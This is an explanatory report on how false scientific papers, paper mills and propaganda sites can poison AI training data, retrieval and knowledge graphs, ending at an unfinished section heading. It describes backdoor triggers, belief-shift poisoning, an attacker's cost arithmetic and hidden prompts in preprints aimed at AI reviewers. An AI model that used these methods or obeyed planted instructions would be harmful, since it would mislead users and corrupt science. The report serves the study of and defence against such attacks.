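# Poisoning the scientific literature to steer AI models

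## How AI models use scientific papers, and what poisoning means

Poisoning the scientific literature means publishing false papers so that AI models will learn from them, or look them up, and pass their claims on to users. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team tried this with bixonimania, an eye condition they had invented and described in two blog posts and two papers. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were answering questions about bixonimania as if it were a real illness, although the team had stated in at least one of the papers that they had made the whole thing up.

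Researchers can submit a paper to a journal, whose editor asks others in the field to read it and advise on whether to publish it. This is called peer review. They can also post the paper as a preprint, on a server that hosts papers before peer review or without it. Osmanovic Thunström's papers were preprints. Interviewed for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she called preprints "academia's sort of tabloids" and said she had expected some filter to keep hers out of the models.

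### Five routes into a model

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. A paper can change these parameters if it is used in training, or it can be included in the material that a system gives the model along with a question, which leaves them unchanged. How long a false claim lasts depends mostly on which of these happens.

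Models take in most of their text during pretraining, when developers scrape up to trillions of tokens, largely from the web, and train the model to predict them. On specialised subjects, much of the relevant text can come from papers. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) found that most of the medical terms in The Pile, a popular public training corpus, came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, and from PubMed's abstracts. A false claim learned during pretraining stays in the parameters for as long as the model is in use, though later training may weaken it. The claim can also carry over into whatever other developers build on that model.

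Retracting a paper does not change a model that has already trained on it. Removing the claim from the model is a problem of "machine unlearning", for which *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference vocabulary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two methods (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Exact unlearning retrains the model without the offending data, either from scratch or from a saved checkpoint. Approximate unlearning adjusts the model's parameters to cancel the data's influence, which takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee that the influence is gone. If the model absorbed the claim early in pretraining, exact unlearning can cost about as much as training the original model.

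Developers also train finished models further on newer or more specialised text, which is called continual pretraining. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that older clinical models such as BioBERT were produced by training on biomedical articles. The text used for such an update is small compared with the original corpus, so each paper makes up a larger share of it. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) gave small models updates that contained a controlled share of false statements about 52 subjects. The models' preferences tended to flip abruptly after long stretches with no visible change. Copying internal states from the clean model into the poisoned one restored at most 56.8% of the flipped answers. This method requires the clean model, so it is more useful for studying the damage than for repairing it. A developer who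 still has the clean model can rerun the update without the bad text, which takes much less computation than starting over, provided somebody finds the problem before the developer has trained the model on several more updates.

Fine-tuning comes later still and uses a far smaller set of examples to shape how the model answers. A paper enters this set only if someone turns it into such examples. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that companies often check these sets by hand, so an outsider has less chance of poisoning them than of poisoning pretraining data. The effect of poisoned examples lasts as long as the tuned version does. The developer can remove it by dropping the bad examples and tuning the same base model again.

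Retrieval doesn't change a model's parameters. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents for material relevant to a question, and the model bases its answer on what the search finds. A research agent, an AI system that finds sources and data, analyses them and writes up results with little human direction, runs many such searches. A false paper can affect answers as soon as the search tool indexes it, without waiting for the next training run, but it affects only the questions that bring it up, and only until the operator deletes it. It is harder to undo what people have already done with those answers. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) describe a possible loop in which an honest scientist publishes what an agent concluded from a corrupted dataset, and the publication makes that dataset look better supported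 to the next agent.

The last route is through databases. Bishop (2026) explains in *Paper Mills* that software scans the literature to build databases for drug development and diagnosis, and that fabricated data in the papers makes these databases wrong. One common form is the knowledge graph, which stores entities such as drugs and diseases and the relations between them ("treats", "causes"). A false sentence in a paper can become a false relation in the graph, where it stays until a curator removes it. Removing it is easy if the database records which paper each relation came from (its provenance). Otherwise, the curator may have to rebuild the graph from papers that someone has checked. Some researchers have proposed checking a model's answers against knowledge graphs as a defence. Gyevnár and colleagues object that the graphs themselves come from the literature, so an attack that corrupted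 enough of it could corrupt the graphs too.

### Backdoors and belief shifts

Data poisoning, in the wide sense, is placing material where a model will learn from it or retrieve it, in order to change what the model says or does. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for an attacker's control over part of the training data, and treat control over documents that a model reads at run time as a separate capability. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick, 2026) also lists corrupted training data and distorted literature retrieval as different threats to science. The wide sense covers both, because the same false paper can corrupt training data and distort retrieval. It does not cover tampering with the training procedure itself, which *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley,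 Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls model poisoning. Someone who can only publish papers cannot do this.

A poisoner may want to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Zhang and colleagues built several into models of up to 7 billion parameters, which they pretrained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison, and then fine-tuned into chatbots. In one attack, the poison trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger string. The chatbots produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger, but without it their output was no more garbled than that of unpoisoned models.

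The other aim is a belief shift, a change in which of two competing claims a model rates as more likely. This needs no trigger. Zhang and colleagues also tested this, with poison that favoured one product over a rival or a false fact over a true one, such as that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. The poisoned chatbots leaned towards the planted answer on questions held back from training, and would do so for any user.

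"Belief" here is shorthand for a number and implies nothing about a mind. Churina and colleagues compute it as

log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the answer. For "What is the capital of France?", with Paris as the true answer and Marseille as the false one, a result above zero means that the model prefers Paris. The size of the number matters as well as its sign. Poison can push it most of the way to zero while every visible answer stays correct, and a plain accuracy test would miss the drift.

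A fraudulent paper is much better suited to shifting a model's beliefs than to planting a backdoor. Papers exist to assert findings, so the false finding is itself the poison, and it needs no odd string that an editor or a data filter might catch. Zhang and colleagues expected their belief texts to pass most filters because they were ordinary English, without the junk text that filters look for. Developers also sometimes have a model rewrite training text before use. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) put poisoned text through such rewriting. The gibberish poison lost its signal, but about two-thirds of the planted belief claims survived in meaningful form. A claim also works on every route into a model. A trigger that has to pass through training is no use in a knowledge graph, whereas "drug A outperforms drug B"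 can be added directly.

However, an attacker trying to shift a model's beliefs is likely to compete with true papers on the same subject, whereas nobody else is writing about an attacker's secret trigger. Fine-tuning also seems to remove much of the effect. Graf and colleagues pretrained models with poison favouring one of two rival companies or products, again at 0.1% of tokens. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poison formatted as a chat between a user and an assistant raised the rate at which the model preferred the favoured name by 19 percentage points, but the gap fell to under 3 points after fine-tuning on clean data. Poison without the chat labels, the version closest to ordinary prose and so to a paper, had no effect on a model of that size after fine-tuning. These models are small by current standards, so the results don't set an upper limit on the effect, but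 they give reason to doubt that a shift in a model before fine-tuning will reach users at full strength.

### Steering and contamination

Many false papers reach models without anyone intending it. Paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent or low-quality papers and sell authorship of them, exist "purely to make money", in Bishop's words, and their income doesn't depend on what chatbots later say. *Generative AI and health misinformation* similarly distinguishes between models passively reproducing falsehoods already in their training data and models being vulnerable to deliberate attack.

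A false claim from a paper mill affects a model's parameters in the same way as one planted by a lobbyist, but the pattern of claims should differ. A mill's customers need publications on more or less any subject, so there is no reason for its errors to support the same conclusion, while someone with an agenda would repeat one claim on one subject. Contamination may well make a model worse informed about a field, but evidence of steering must also show that the attacker can choose which way the model's answer moves.

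Gyevnár and colleagues tested this. For each of five topics, they made two corrupted versions of a real dataset, one designed to make a research agent reject a hypothesis that the real data supported and the other to make it exaggerate the effect. In 450 runs with three commercial agents, the two versions succeeded at statistically indistinguishable rates (p = 0.70), and just under half of all runs ended in the false conclusion without a caveat. An attacker could therefore choose the direction of the error. But the agents fetched these datasets at run time, and the experiment involved no false papers or training. The result is good evidence about retrieval but provides little evidence about whether papers can steer what a model learns.

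### The chain an attacker has to complete

To steer a model through the literature, an attacker has to produce papers and get them published or posted. The papers then have to be collected into a training corpus or a search index and change the model's answers, and the attack has to go unnoticed. Each of these steps can fail and can be measured.

For production the numbers are the cost of a paper and how many the attacker can turn out. For publication it is the share of false submissions that get through, which is awkward to estimate because the successes are the ones nobody has found. For collection it is the inclusion probability, the chance that a document placed in public ends up in a final training corpus. Graf and colleagues worked this out for comments planted on web pages by splitting it into three parts:

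P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

The probabilities multiply because each applies only to what got through the previous step. The measured values were 0.034, 0.719 and 0.055, and their product is about 0.13%. An attacker therefore needs about n/0.0013 attempts to get n documents into the corpus, or roughly 190,000 attempts for the 250 documents that earlier experiments had found sufficient for a backdoor. Papers reach the corpus through other channels and would have their own probabilities. They would probably pass the filters more often than comment pages, because they are long and fluent, but each attempt costs far more.

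Researchers can measure the poison's effect by training two models that differ only in whether their training data was poisoned and comparing their answers. Fendley and colleagues use "efficiency" for the size of the effect relative to the amount of poison, and "persistence" for how well the effect holds up under later training on clean data or under defences. They also distinguish the stealth of the poisoned data from the stealth of the poisoned model, and an attacker who poisons the literature needs both.

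Poisoning has been hard to detect in tests so far. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* notes that having experts read a whole training corpus is impractical and far too expensive. Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of training tokens with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to pass on medical errors but matched clean models on standard benchmarks. The research agents that Gyevnár and colleagues tested flagged the manipulation in 6% of runs. A paper aimed at search has to stay online for as long as the attacker wants it to work, whereas one aimed at pretraining only has to go unnoticed until the developers finalise their corpus. A retraction a month later would be too late to keep it out of that model's training data.

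## Who has planted papers or web text to shift opinion

Planting false papers costs money, so only those who gain when people believe the claims have reason to do it. Paper mills don't gain this way, so the likelier attackers are companies whose sales depend on a scientific finding and governments that want to spread their version of events. Both have spent decades trying to influence human readers, and AI models now process much of the same text.

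### Tobacco

In 1969 someone at the cigarette manufacturer Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "Doubt is our product" and that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The memo was about advertising, and its author wanted cigarette advertisements to carry editorial text defending smoking, according to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*. Gyevnár and colleagues, though, treat it as a template for corporate scientific fraud, in which a company covertly works its own view into research papers.

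In 1954 the six major US tobacco manufacturers created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* describes the council as a source of lucrative work for scientists willing to cast doubt on the evidence against cigarettes. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) used internal industry documents to examine how company lawyers helped select research projects and how the industry used the results to influence policy. The Disinformation Chronicle's *Monsanto's Ghostwriting to Influence Science and Media* cites court documents showing that in 1991 the Tobacco Institute paid Gio Gori $30,077 to write a paper about tobacco smoke, which the journal Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology published.

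Creating doubt is easier than winning an argument, because the sponsor only needs people to think the question is still open. Likewise, a sponsor targeting a model would only need to make it nearly as likely to give the false answer as the true one, or to get a chatbot to tell its users that the studies conflict.

### The ghostwritten glyphosate review

Nine years after Gori's payment, the same journal published a review of the safety of glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup. It concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. The three named authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, did not work for Monsanto, which developed Roundup. But in 2017, a lawsuit revealed internal emails in which Monsanto employees discussed their part in writing the review.

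The New Lede's *Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) quotes Lisa Drake, who worked on government affairs at Monsanto. In May 2000 she praised seven colleagues for three years of work that included writing, review and "relationship building with the papers' authors". She expected the review, which the journal has since retracted, to become "the" reference on glyphosate safety. Monsanto planned to use it to defend Roundup around the world and to distinguish the brand from generic versions.

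Fifteen years later, a Monsanto scientist, William Heydens, suggested doing the same. Monsanto expected a bad result from an upcoming assessment of glyphosate by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization. *Roundup litigation discovery documents* (Krimsky and Gillam, 2018) reproduces his email. To keep the cost down, Heydens wrote, Monsanto could write parts of a new paper itself, and outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He reminded his colleagues that they had handled the 2000 review that way. In March 2015, IARC classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans.

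Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, denies that anyone hid the company's role. It points to the review's acknowledgements, but these thank Monsanto scientists for their contributions and "scientific support" without naming them as writers. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that Williams's college investigated and found "no evidence" that he had broken its rule against ghostwritten papers.

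The review did become a standard reference. Retraction Watch reports 614 citations from the Web of Science database, while its defenders count more than 1,200. In *The afterlife of a ghost-written paper* (2025), Alexander Kaurov, a researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, found that the review was among the 0.1% most cited papers on glyphosate. According to the abstract, which Nestle (2025) quotes, academic and other citations mostly carried no caveat, even after the emails came out.

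Kaurov and Oreskes describe some of these citations in *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (Undark, 2025). Public health agencies, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, kept citing the review after 2017. Several Wikipedia editors tried to add a note about who had written it, but more senior editors kept the note out, arguing that the paper had passed peer review and had not been retracted. Many AI models train on Wikipedia, so the review could have influenced them through the articles that cite it, even if a developer excluded the paper itself. The citation counts don't measure how much it changed the conclusions of any model or regulator.

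The journal posted the retraction notice in November 2025, 25 years after publishing the review and eight years after the emails became public. Kaurov and Oreskes had complained to the journal on July 25, 2025. Its co-editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg, told Retraction Watch that theirs was the first complaint to reach him directly, and that the journal could have acted in 2017. Besides the hidden authorship, he objected that the review based its conclusions about cancer only on unpublished Monsanto studies.

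*Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, July 2026), an editorial with 66 signatories, called for the journal to reverse its decision. The signatories argue that the retraction notice identifies no scientific flaw, that the missing studies belonged to competitors who would not have shared them, and that later reviewers with fuller access reached the same conclusion. Some of this support is less independent than it looks. One of the later reviews is a 2015 paper led by Helmut Greim, and Krimsky and Gillam quote a memo in which a Monsanto toxicologist wrote that he "ghost wrote" it, though Bayer points out that he is also one of its named authors. Greim signed the editorial, as did Gori, who edited the journal from 2002 to 2009. But the signatories also cite assessments by European and UN bodies, which are harder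 to dismiss. Van den Berg has refused to reverse the retraction.

The case therefore shows that Monsanto concealed its part in the writing, but not whether the conclusion was wrong. A sponsor can bias a review without inventing any data, by choosing which studies to include and whose names go on it, so software that looks for fabricated data would not detect the bias.

Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that the publisher Taylor & Francis is examining the Greim paper and a 2013 paper by Larry Kier and David Kirkland. Kirkland denies that anyone ghostwrote the 2013 paper, and a co-author of the Greim paper stands by it. According to a Mother Jones investigation summarised in SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a "Ghost Writer"* (2026), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)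 knew for nearly a decade that Monsanto had ghostwritten the 2013 paper and kept relying on it. The agency told The New Lede that it had never relied on the 2000 review, but Krimsky and Gillam found the review among the references for the EPA's 2016 finding on glyphosate.

A sponsor can also change the balance of the literature by getting papers retracted. In 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues published a study reporting harm in rats exposed to Roundup and to genetically modified corn. Krimsky and Gillam found documents showing that Monsanto officials had organised the campaign for its retraction and had agreed among themselves that the company should not appear to be behind it. Academic scientists also criticised the study. The journal's editor, who had signed a consulting agreement with Monsanto at $400 an hour, retracted it in 2013 as inconclusive, though he said he had found no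 fraud.

### The Pravda network

These papers were all aimed at human readers. The best-known suspected attempt to influence AI models involves news sites. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed Portal Kombat, also called the Pravda network. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes it as more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe in many languages. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. It copies material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing its own, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

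The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at people, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". The group inferred the operators' purpose, whereas Monsanto's employees stated their own in writing.

A month later the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. From Britain and Switzerland, they repeatedly asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions based on the network's claims. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. They also criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full set of questions, using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counting answers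 that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered, rather than the three questions about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause was probably "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little reliable information, rather than successful grooming.

However, the two explanations can both be true. Anyone who publishes millions of articles will fill some voids, and may do so deliberately. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create voids artificially. Their results are good evidence that flooding the web failed to change answers on well-covered subjects, but they can't show what the operators intended. The 5% figure also leaves out a milder effect. About a third of the answers that cited Pravda sites without supporting the claim presented the sites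 as one side of "conflicting reports", which is the outcome Brown & Williamson sought in its memo.

Later audits found higher rates, mostly where the questions were harder or the language was different:

- The think tank Demos analysed about 3,000 answers from five models on claims by a sanctioned Russian propaganda body. Roughly one in six supported or amplified the claims, and another 31% used them without mentioning where they came from, as InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports.
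- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers each.
- Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers about the 2026 Latvian election from four AI assistants. Answers in Russian cited sources that hostile states own or influence 34.6% of the time, against 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian.

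GDI's 70% comes from questions chosen because they were likely to produce bad answers, so it is a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see. The Latvian figures count citations, some of which may have been critical. Citations did not rise before the election, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the gap between languages mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. Across the audits, how much had been written about a topic mattered a great deal. If this also holds in science, a sponsor would find it easier to sway models on a new compound that few people have studied than on glyphosate, on which the EPA says it has reviewed more than 6,000 studies. Bixonimania, the invented eye disease, was an extreme case, since nobody else had written about it.

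### State media in training data

Chatbot audits mostly show what a system finds when it searches. The clearest evidence that a sponsor's text can influence a model through training concerns ordinary state media, which governments produce for human readers. In a 2026 Nature paper, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues matched 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus, to text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. These made up 1.64% of the corpus's Chinese-language documents, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia.

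They then further pretrained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on such text. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Commercial models showed a matching pattern. Human raters who did not know which answer was which judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. The result for commercial models is a correlation, and other differences between Chinese and English text could contribute to it. The training experiment shows cause and effect, but in an older and fairly small model.

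A government's share of crawled text can also grow when other publishers block the crawlers. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, sorted the state media in English web crawls into outlets under state editorial control and independent ones such as the BBC. Controlled outlets' share of this state media rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, and the last sharp rise came largely from independent publishers blocking the crawlers. State media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of Uyghur pages. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media before asking about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims.

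A similar effect could occur in scientific publishing. If reputable journals block AI companies while dubious ones allow access, dubious papers will make up a larger share of models' training data, even if nobody plants any.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints, from 14 institutions in eight countries, contained hidden instructions for AI tools to review them favourably. One author defended the practice as a way to catch reviewers who broke the rules by letting AI do their work.

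The hidden text is a command to whichever system is reading the paper, meant to get that one paper accepted. A false finding, by contrast, could change what models tell other people about the world. But the hidden text does show that some scientists with ordinary career motives will tamper with a paper when they expect a machine to judge it, and that they can post the result on a preprint server.

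### How the cases compare

| Case | Sponsor | Target | Known cost | Duration | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco research | Cigarette manufacturers | The public and policymakers | $30,077 for one paper in 1991 | Decades, from 1954 | No figure for change in opinion |
| Glyphosate review | Monsanto | Regulators and customers | Three years' work by seven employees | 25 years from publication to retraction | 614 to over 1,200 citations |
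| Pravda network | Pro-Russian operators | Apparently chatbots | No figure | Public since February 2024 | False claims in 5% to 33% of test answers |
| Chinese state media | Chinese government | Mainly people | No figure | Ongoing | More favourable answers nearly 80% of the time after further training |
| Hidden instructions | The papers' own authors | AI reviewers | Almost nothing | Reported in July 2025 | No figure |

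The effects can't be compared directly, because citations measure how widely a paper spread, while the chatbot figures depend heavily on which questions the testers asked. Tobacco companies and Monsanto, the sponsors with the strongest motive to distort science, wrote for human readers. The Pravda network appears to write for machines, but it publishes news rather than research.

None of these cases shows a sponsor publishing fraudulent papers to bias a model. Those who have tried something similar, such as Osmanovic Thunström with bixonimania and Gyevnár and colleagues with corrupted datasets, were researchers testing whether it would work. In 2026, Gyevnár and colleagues described their scenario as "so far unobserved". That is weak reassurance, because a successful attempt would be hard to detect. The public learned of Monsanto's part in the 2000 review only 17 years later, after people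 with cancer sued the company and their lawyers obtained its emails.

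## What paper mills sell, at what price and on what scale

Paper mills produce papers in bulk and arrange for journals to publish them, so a sponsor who wanted false papers today would not have to recruit scientists one by one, as Monsanto did. Many mills advertise openly on social media, and their adverts give the best available figures for what it would cost to put a false claim into the literature hundreds of times.

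### From manuscript to journal

Some mills buy manuscripts from dishonest scientists and others write their own, according to The New York Times (2025). The topics are often imitated or plagiarised from published papers, as Richardson, Hong and Abalkina note in *BuyTheBy* (2026), a dataset of 18,710 adverts from seven mills. Mills also seem to work in batches. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) linked 2,213 papers that readers had flagged for containing the same images as other papers. Papers that shared images mostly appeared around the same time and with the same publishers, as they would if a mill were reusing one stock of images.

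The mill then sells places on the list of authors, usually before publication. A typical advert gives the title, the standing of the target journal and a price for each available place, with the first author paying the most. In March 2024 an Iraqi mill offered places on a paper about household solar power for $350 to $600, and said that the manuscript had already been through revision at the journal Energy Systems. Retraction Watch's *Buying a first author slot* reports that the journal published a paper with the same title six months later.

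Brokers often get the papers accepted, by connecting the people who produce fraudulent papers with journals that will take them. Richardson and colleagues followed one such business, the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), through archived copies of its website. ARDA listed the journals in which it could guarantee publication, 14 in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024. Customers want journals that appear in Scopus or Web of Science, the databases many universities use to decide which publications count. Scopus later dropped a third of the journals it indexed that were on ARDA's 2020 list, compared with 0.5% of all its active journals. ARDA replaced the dropped journals with new ones, a practice Richardson and colleagues call "journal hopping". Removing a journal from a database therefore does little harm to a broker's business. Many of the papers had nothing to do with the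 journal's subject, such as one on roasting hazelnuts that appeared in a journal about HIV/AIDS care.

A broker can only guarantee publication with help from inside the journal. PLOS ONE, a large general journal, names the editor who handled each paper, so Richardson and colleagues could test whether some editors had accepted more papers that were later retracted or publicly criticised than chance would explain. They flagged 45 people, 0.25% of the journal's editors, who had handled 1.3% of its papers but 30.2% of those it retracted. More than half of the 45 had also written papers that PLOS ONE retracted. The test can't distinguish editors paid by a mill from friends doing each other favours, but *BuyTheBy* cites a 2024 investigation in which an editor was offered $3,000 for each mill paper they accepted. Mills also invent peer reviewers and place their own agents on editorial boards, according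 to GIJN's *Telltale Data Signs of Bogus Scientific Papers and Fraudulent Academic Research*.

After publication, a customer can also buy citations, and the Swiss research magazine Horizons gives the example of 100 for $1,000. Yagmur Ozturk, who studies paper mills, says in the interview *Si les éditeurs ne font rien, ils seront bientôt débordés* (Berroir, 2026) that some mills also help with visa applications. One mill covered in *BuyTheBy* sold places on patents, editorships of textbooks and awards.

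All of these can help a buyer's career. Many Indian students and academics have to meet publication targets to graduate or win promotion, and patents also count towards promotion. In China, where the earliest reports of mills came from, biomedical researchers needed publications to graduate or advance. Richardson and colleagues cite a survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, having someone else write theirs, or writing for others. Buyers face little legal risk, since the trade is unethical but legal in many countries, as Anna Abalkina, who studies academic corruption at the Free University of Berlin, told Horizons.

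### What a place on the author list costs

Until recently, published prices came from individual investigations. For *BuyTheBy*, Richardson, Hong and Abalkina extracted 51,812 dated prices from adverts that mills in India, Iraq, Uzbekistan, Latvia, Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan had posted on Telegram or their own websites. The median price of a first-author position was $788, with a range of $57 to $5,631. Later positions cost less, with medians of $676 for the second author, $570 for the third, $560 for the fourth and $420 for the fifth.

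Almost $800 buys only the first place in the author list, though Times Higher Education's *Price of a scientific article* (2026) described it as the charge for a typical ghostwritten paper. If the mill sells five positions at the median prices, the whole paper brings in about $3,000.

| Period | Seller | Product | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | A Chinese firm | Author position, Web of Science journal | $1,600 to $26,300 |
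| 2019–2021 | A Russian firm | Author position | €180 to €5,000 |
| 2020–2026 | Seven mills in *BuyTheBy* | First-author position | Median $788 |
| June–July 2024 | An Indian mill in *BuyTheBy* | Third to fifth author, engineering conference | About $60 to $84 |
| September 2026 | A mill approached by Estonian reporters | Author position | $800 |

The Estonian figure comes from the public broadcaster ERR, whose reporters contacted seven sellers. Offers began to arrive within half an hour, according to Daily Baltic's *Paper mills offered research paper authorship for up to $800* (2026). Sellers also make unsolicited offers to researchers. In August 2026 a firm calling itself Springer Journals Online, which has no connection with the publisher Springer, offered paid co-authorship to the computer scientist Richard Fateman, according to Retraction Watch's *A company named Springer that isn’t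 the publisher is offering authorship* (2026).

Richardson attributes most of the spread in prices to differences in customers' incomes. The Indian mill charged less than $150 for any position on a paper, while the highest prices came from Russia. The medians therefore depend heavily on which mills the dataset includes. The dataset omits China and Iran, where Richardson says some of the biggest mills operate, and it lists asking prices, which may differ from what customers pay.

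### How fast the trade is growing

To estimate growth, Richardson and colleagues combined several specialists' lists of papers probably produced by mills into one list of 32,786 papers. The specialists had looked for features that unrelated papers should not share, such as identical images, and for "tortured phrases", the odd synonyms left behind by software that disguises copied text. Richardson and colleagues compared the growth in the number of these papers with the growth in retracted papers and in papers that had drawn comments on PubPeer, a website where scientists mostly report problems in published work.

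They describe each trend by its doubling time. If a quantity doubles every d years, then after t years

N(t) = N(0) × 2^(t/d)

The number of suspected mill papers doubled every 1.5 years, compared with 3.3 years for retracted papers, 3.6 years for papers with PubPeer comments and 15 years for all scientific papers. If those rates held, the ratio of suspected mill papers to retracted ones would double about every two years and nine months. Journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected mill papers that Richardson and colleagues could find in OpenAlex, a large open index of research. They projected that only about a quarter of all suspected mill papers would ever be retracted.

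The growth rate is less certain than the low retraction rate. Richardson and colleagues could count only the papers that somebody had caught, and they acknowledge that the count could rise because more people are looking for fraud, even if the amount of fraud stayed the same. Taylor & Francis's caseload could have grown for the same reason. Its ethics team handled 175 cases in 2019, none involving paper mills, and almost 4,000 in 2023, about half involving them. The low retraction rate doesn't depend on the trend. Most papers that specialists had already identified as suspicious had not been retracted.

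Estimates of how many papers come from mills vary widely. The 32,786 papers are about 0.01% of everything in OpenAlex, but this compares only the cases found so far with the whole recorded literature. Adam Day, whose company Clear Skies sells detection software, told GIJN that mills may have produced up to 2% of the several million works published in 2022, and about 3% in biology and medicine. *Patterns of Paper Mill Papers and Retraction Challenges* (Abalkina and Kleiner) cites an estimate of 400,000 mill papers, of which journals had retracted or corrected only 56,000. Even 56,000 seems too high, since GIJN gives nearly the same number, 55,000, for retractions of every kind. *Tracking the Retracted Paper Mill Articles* (Cheng, Yang and Allen, 2026) found 10,409 retractions attributed to mills in Retraction Watch's database up to 2024.

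### Matching adverts to published papers

An advert shows that someone offered a paper for sale, but not that a publisher accepted it. Research Information's *Paper mills expose global market for authorship fraud, Nature analysis finds* reports that journalists at Nature checked more than 600 adverts for about 400 papers and found 53, or about 13%, published under the advertised title. The true share is probably higher, because mills change titles between the advert and publication to protect their customers.

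In *Opening Pandora's box*, Abalkina, Kunešová and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale for a single publisher, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that publishes at least 300,000 conference papers a year. Conferences matter more than journals in some branches of computing and engineering, and their proceedings come out quickly. The researchers gathered adverts from more than 200 social media channels, used software to compare the titles with IEEE's proceedings, and had people check the results. Of 4,407 distinct titles advertised between 2021 and 2025, 2,062 (47%) matched papers in 366 proceedings. Ozturk, a co-author, told Berroir that they had expected to find about a hundred offers, half of them leading to a publication.

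According to China Science Daily's *数百条通过广告购买的论文最终刊发* (2026), which summarises a report in Science, more than 90% of the matched papers had at least one author in India, and at some conferences up to 73% of all papers listed exactly six authors. Abalkina suspects that nobody will pay for a seventh position because IEEE's web pages make that name less visible. Local organisations run many of the affected conferences under contract, and IEEE usually checks their peer review only after a problem comes to light.

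A matching title is strong evidence that someone tried to sell the paper, though it does not prove that every author paid, and some may have done real work. IEEE has largely accepted this evidence. By mid-August 2026 it had retracted 66 of the 2,062 papers. In late October it retracted 1,417 conference papers at once, which specialists called the largest single batch in academic publishing, bringing the total from Abalkina and colleagues' list to 1,622. China Science Daily's *创纪录的撤稿* (2026) reports that the retraction notices say the papers may have been sold.

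IEEE says that the batch made up less than 0.06% of its conference papers over six years, according to Research Information's *IEEE retracts approximately 1,400 papers following integrity review*. But the papers were concentrated at certain conferences. Matched papers made up over 10% of the programme at conferences that had 25 or more of them, and over 20% at three conferences. For someone planning to plant papers, the overall share matters less than the fact that some conferences accepted dozens. Abalkina and colleagues probably missed many adverts, because sellers often delete them after a few weeks or months.

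### What generative AI changes

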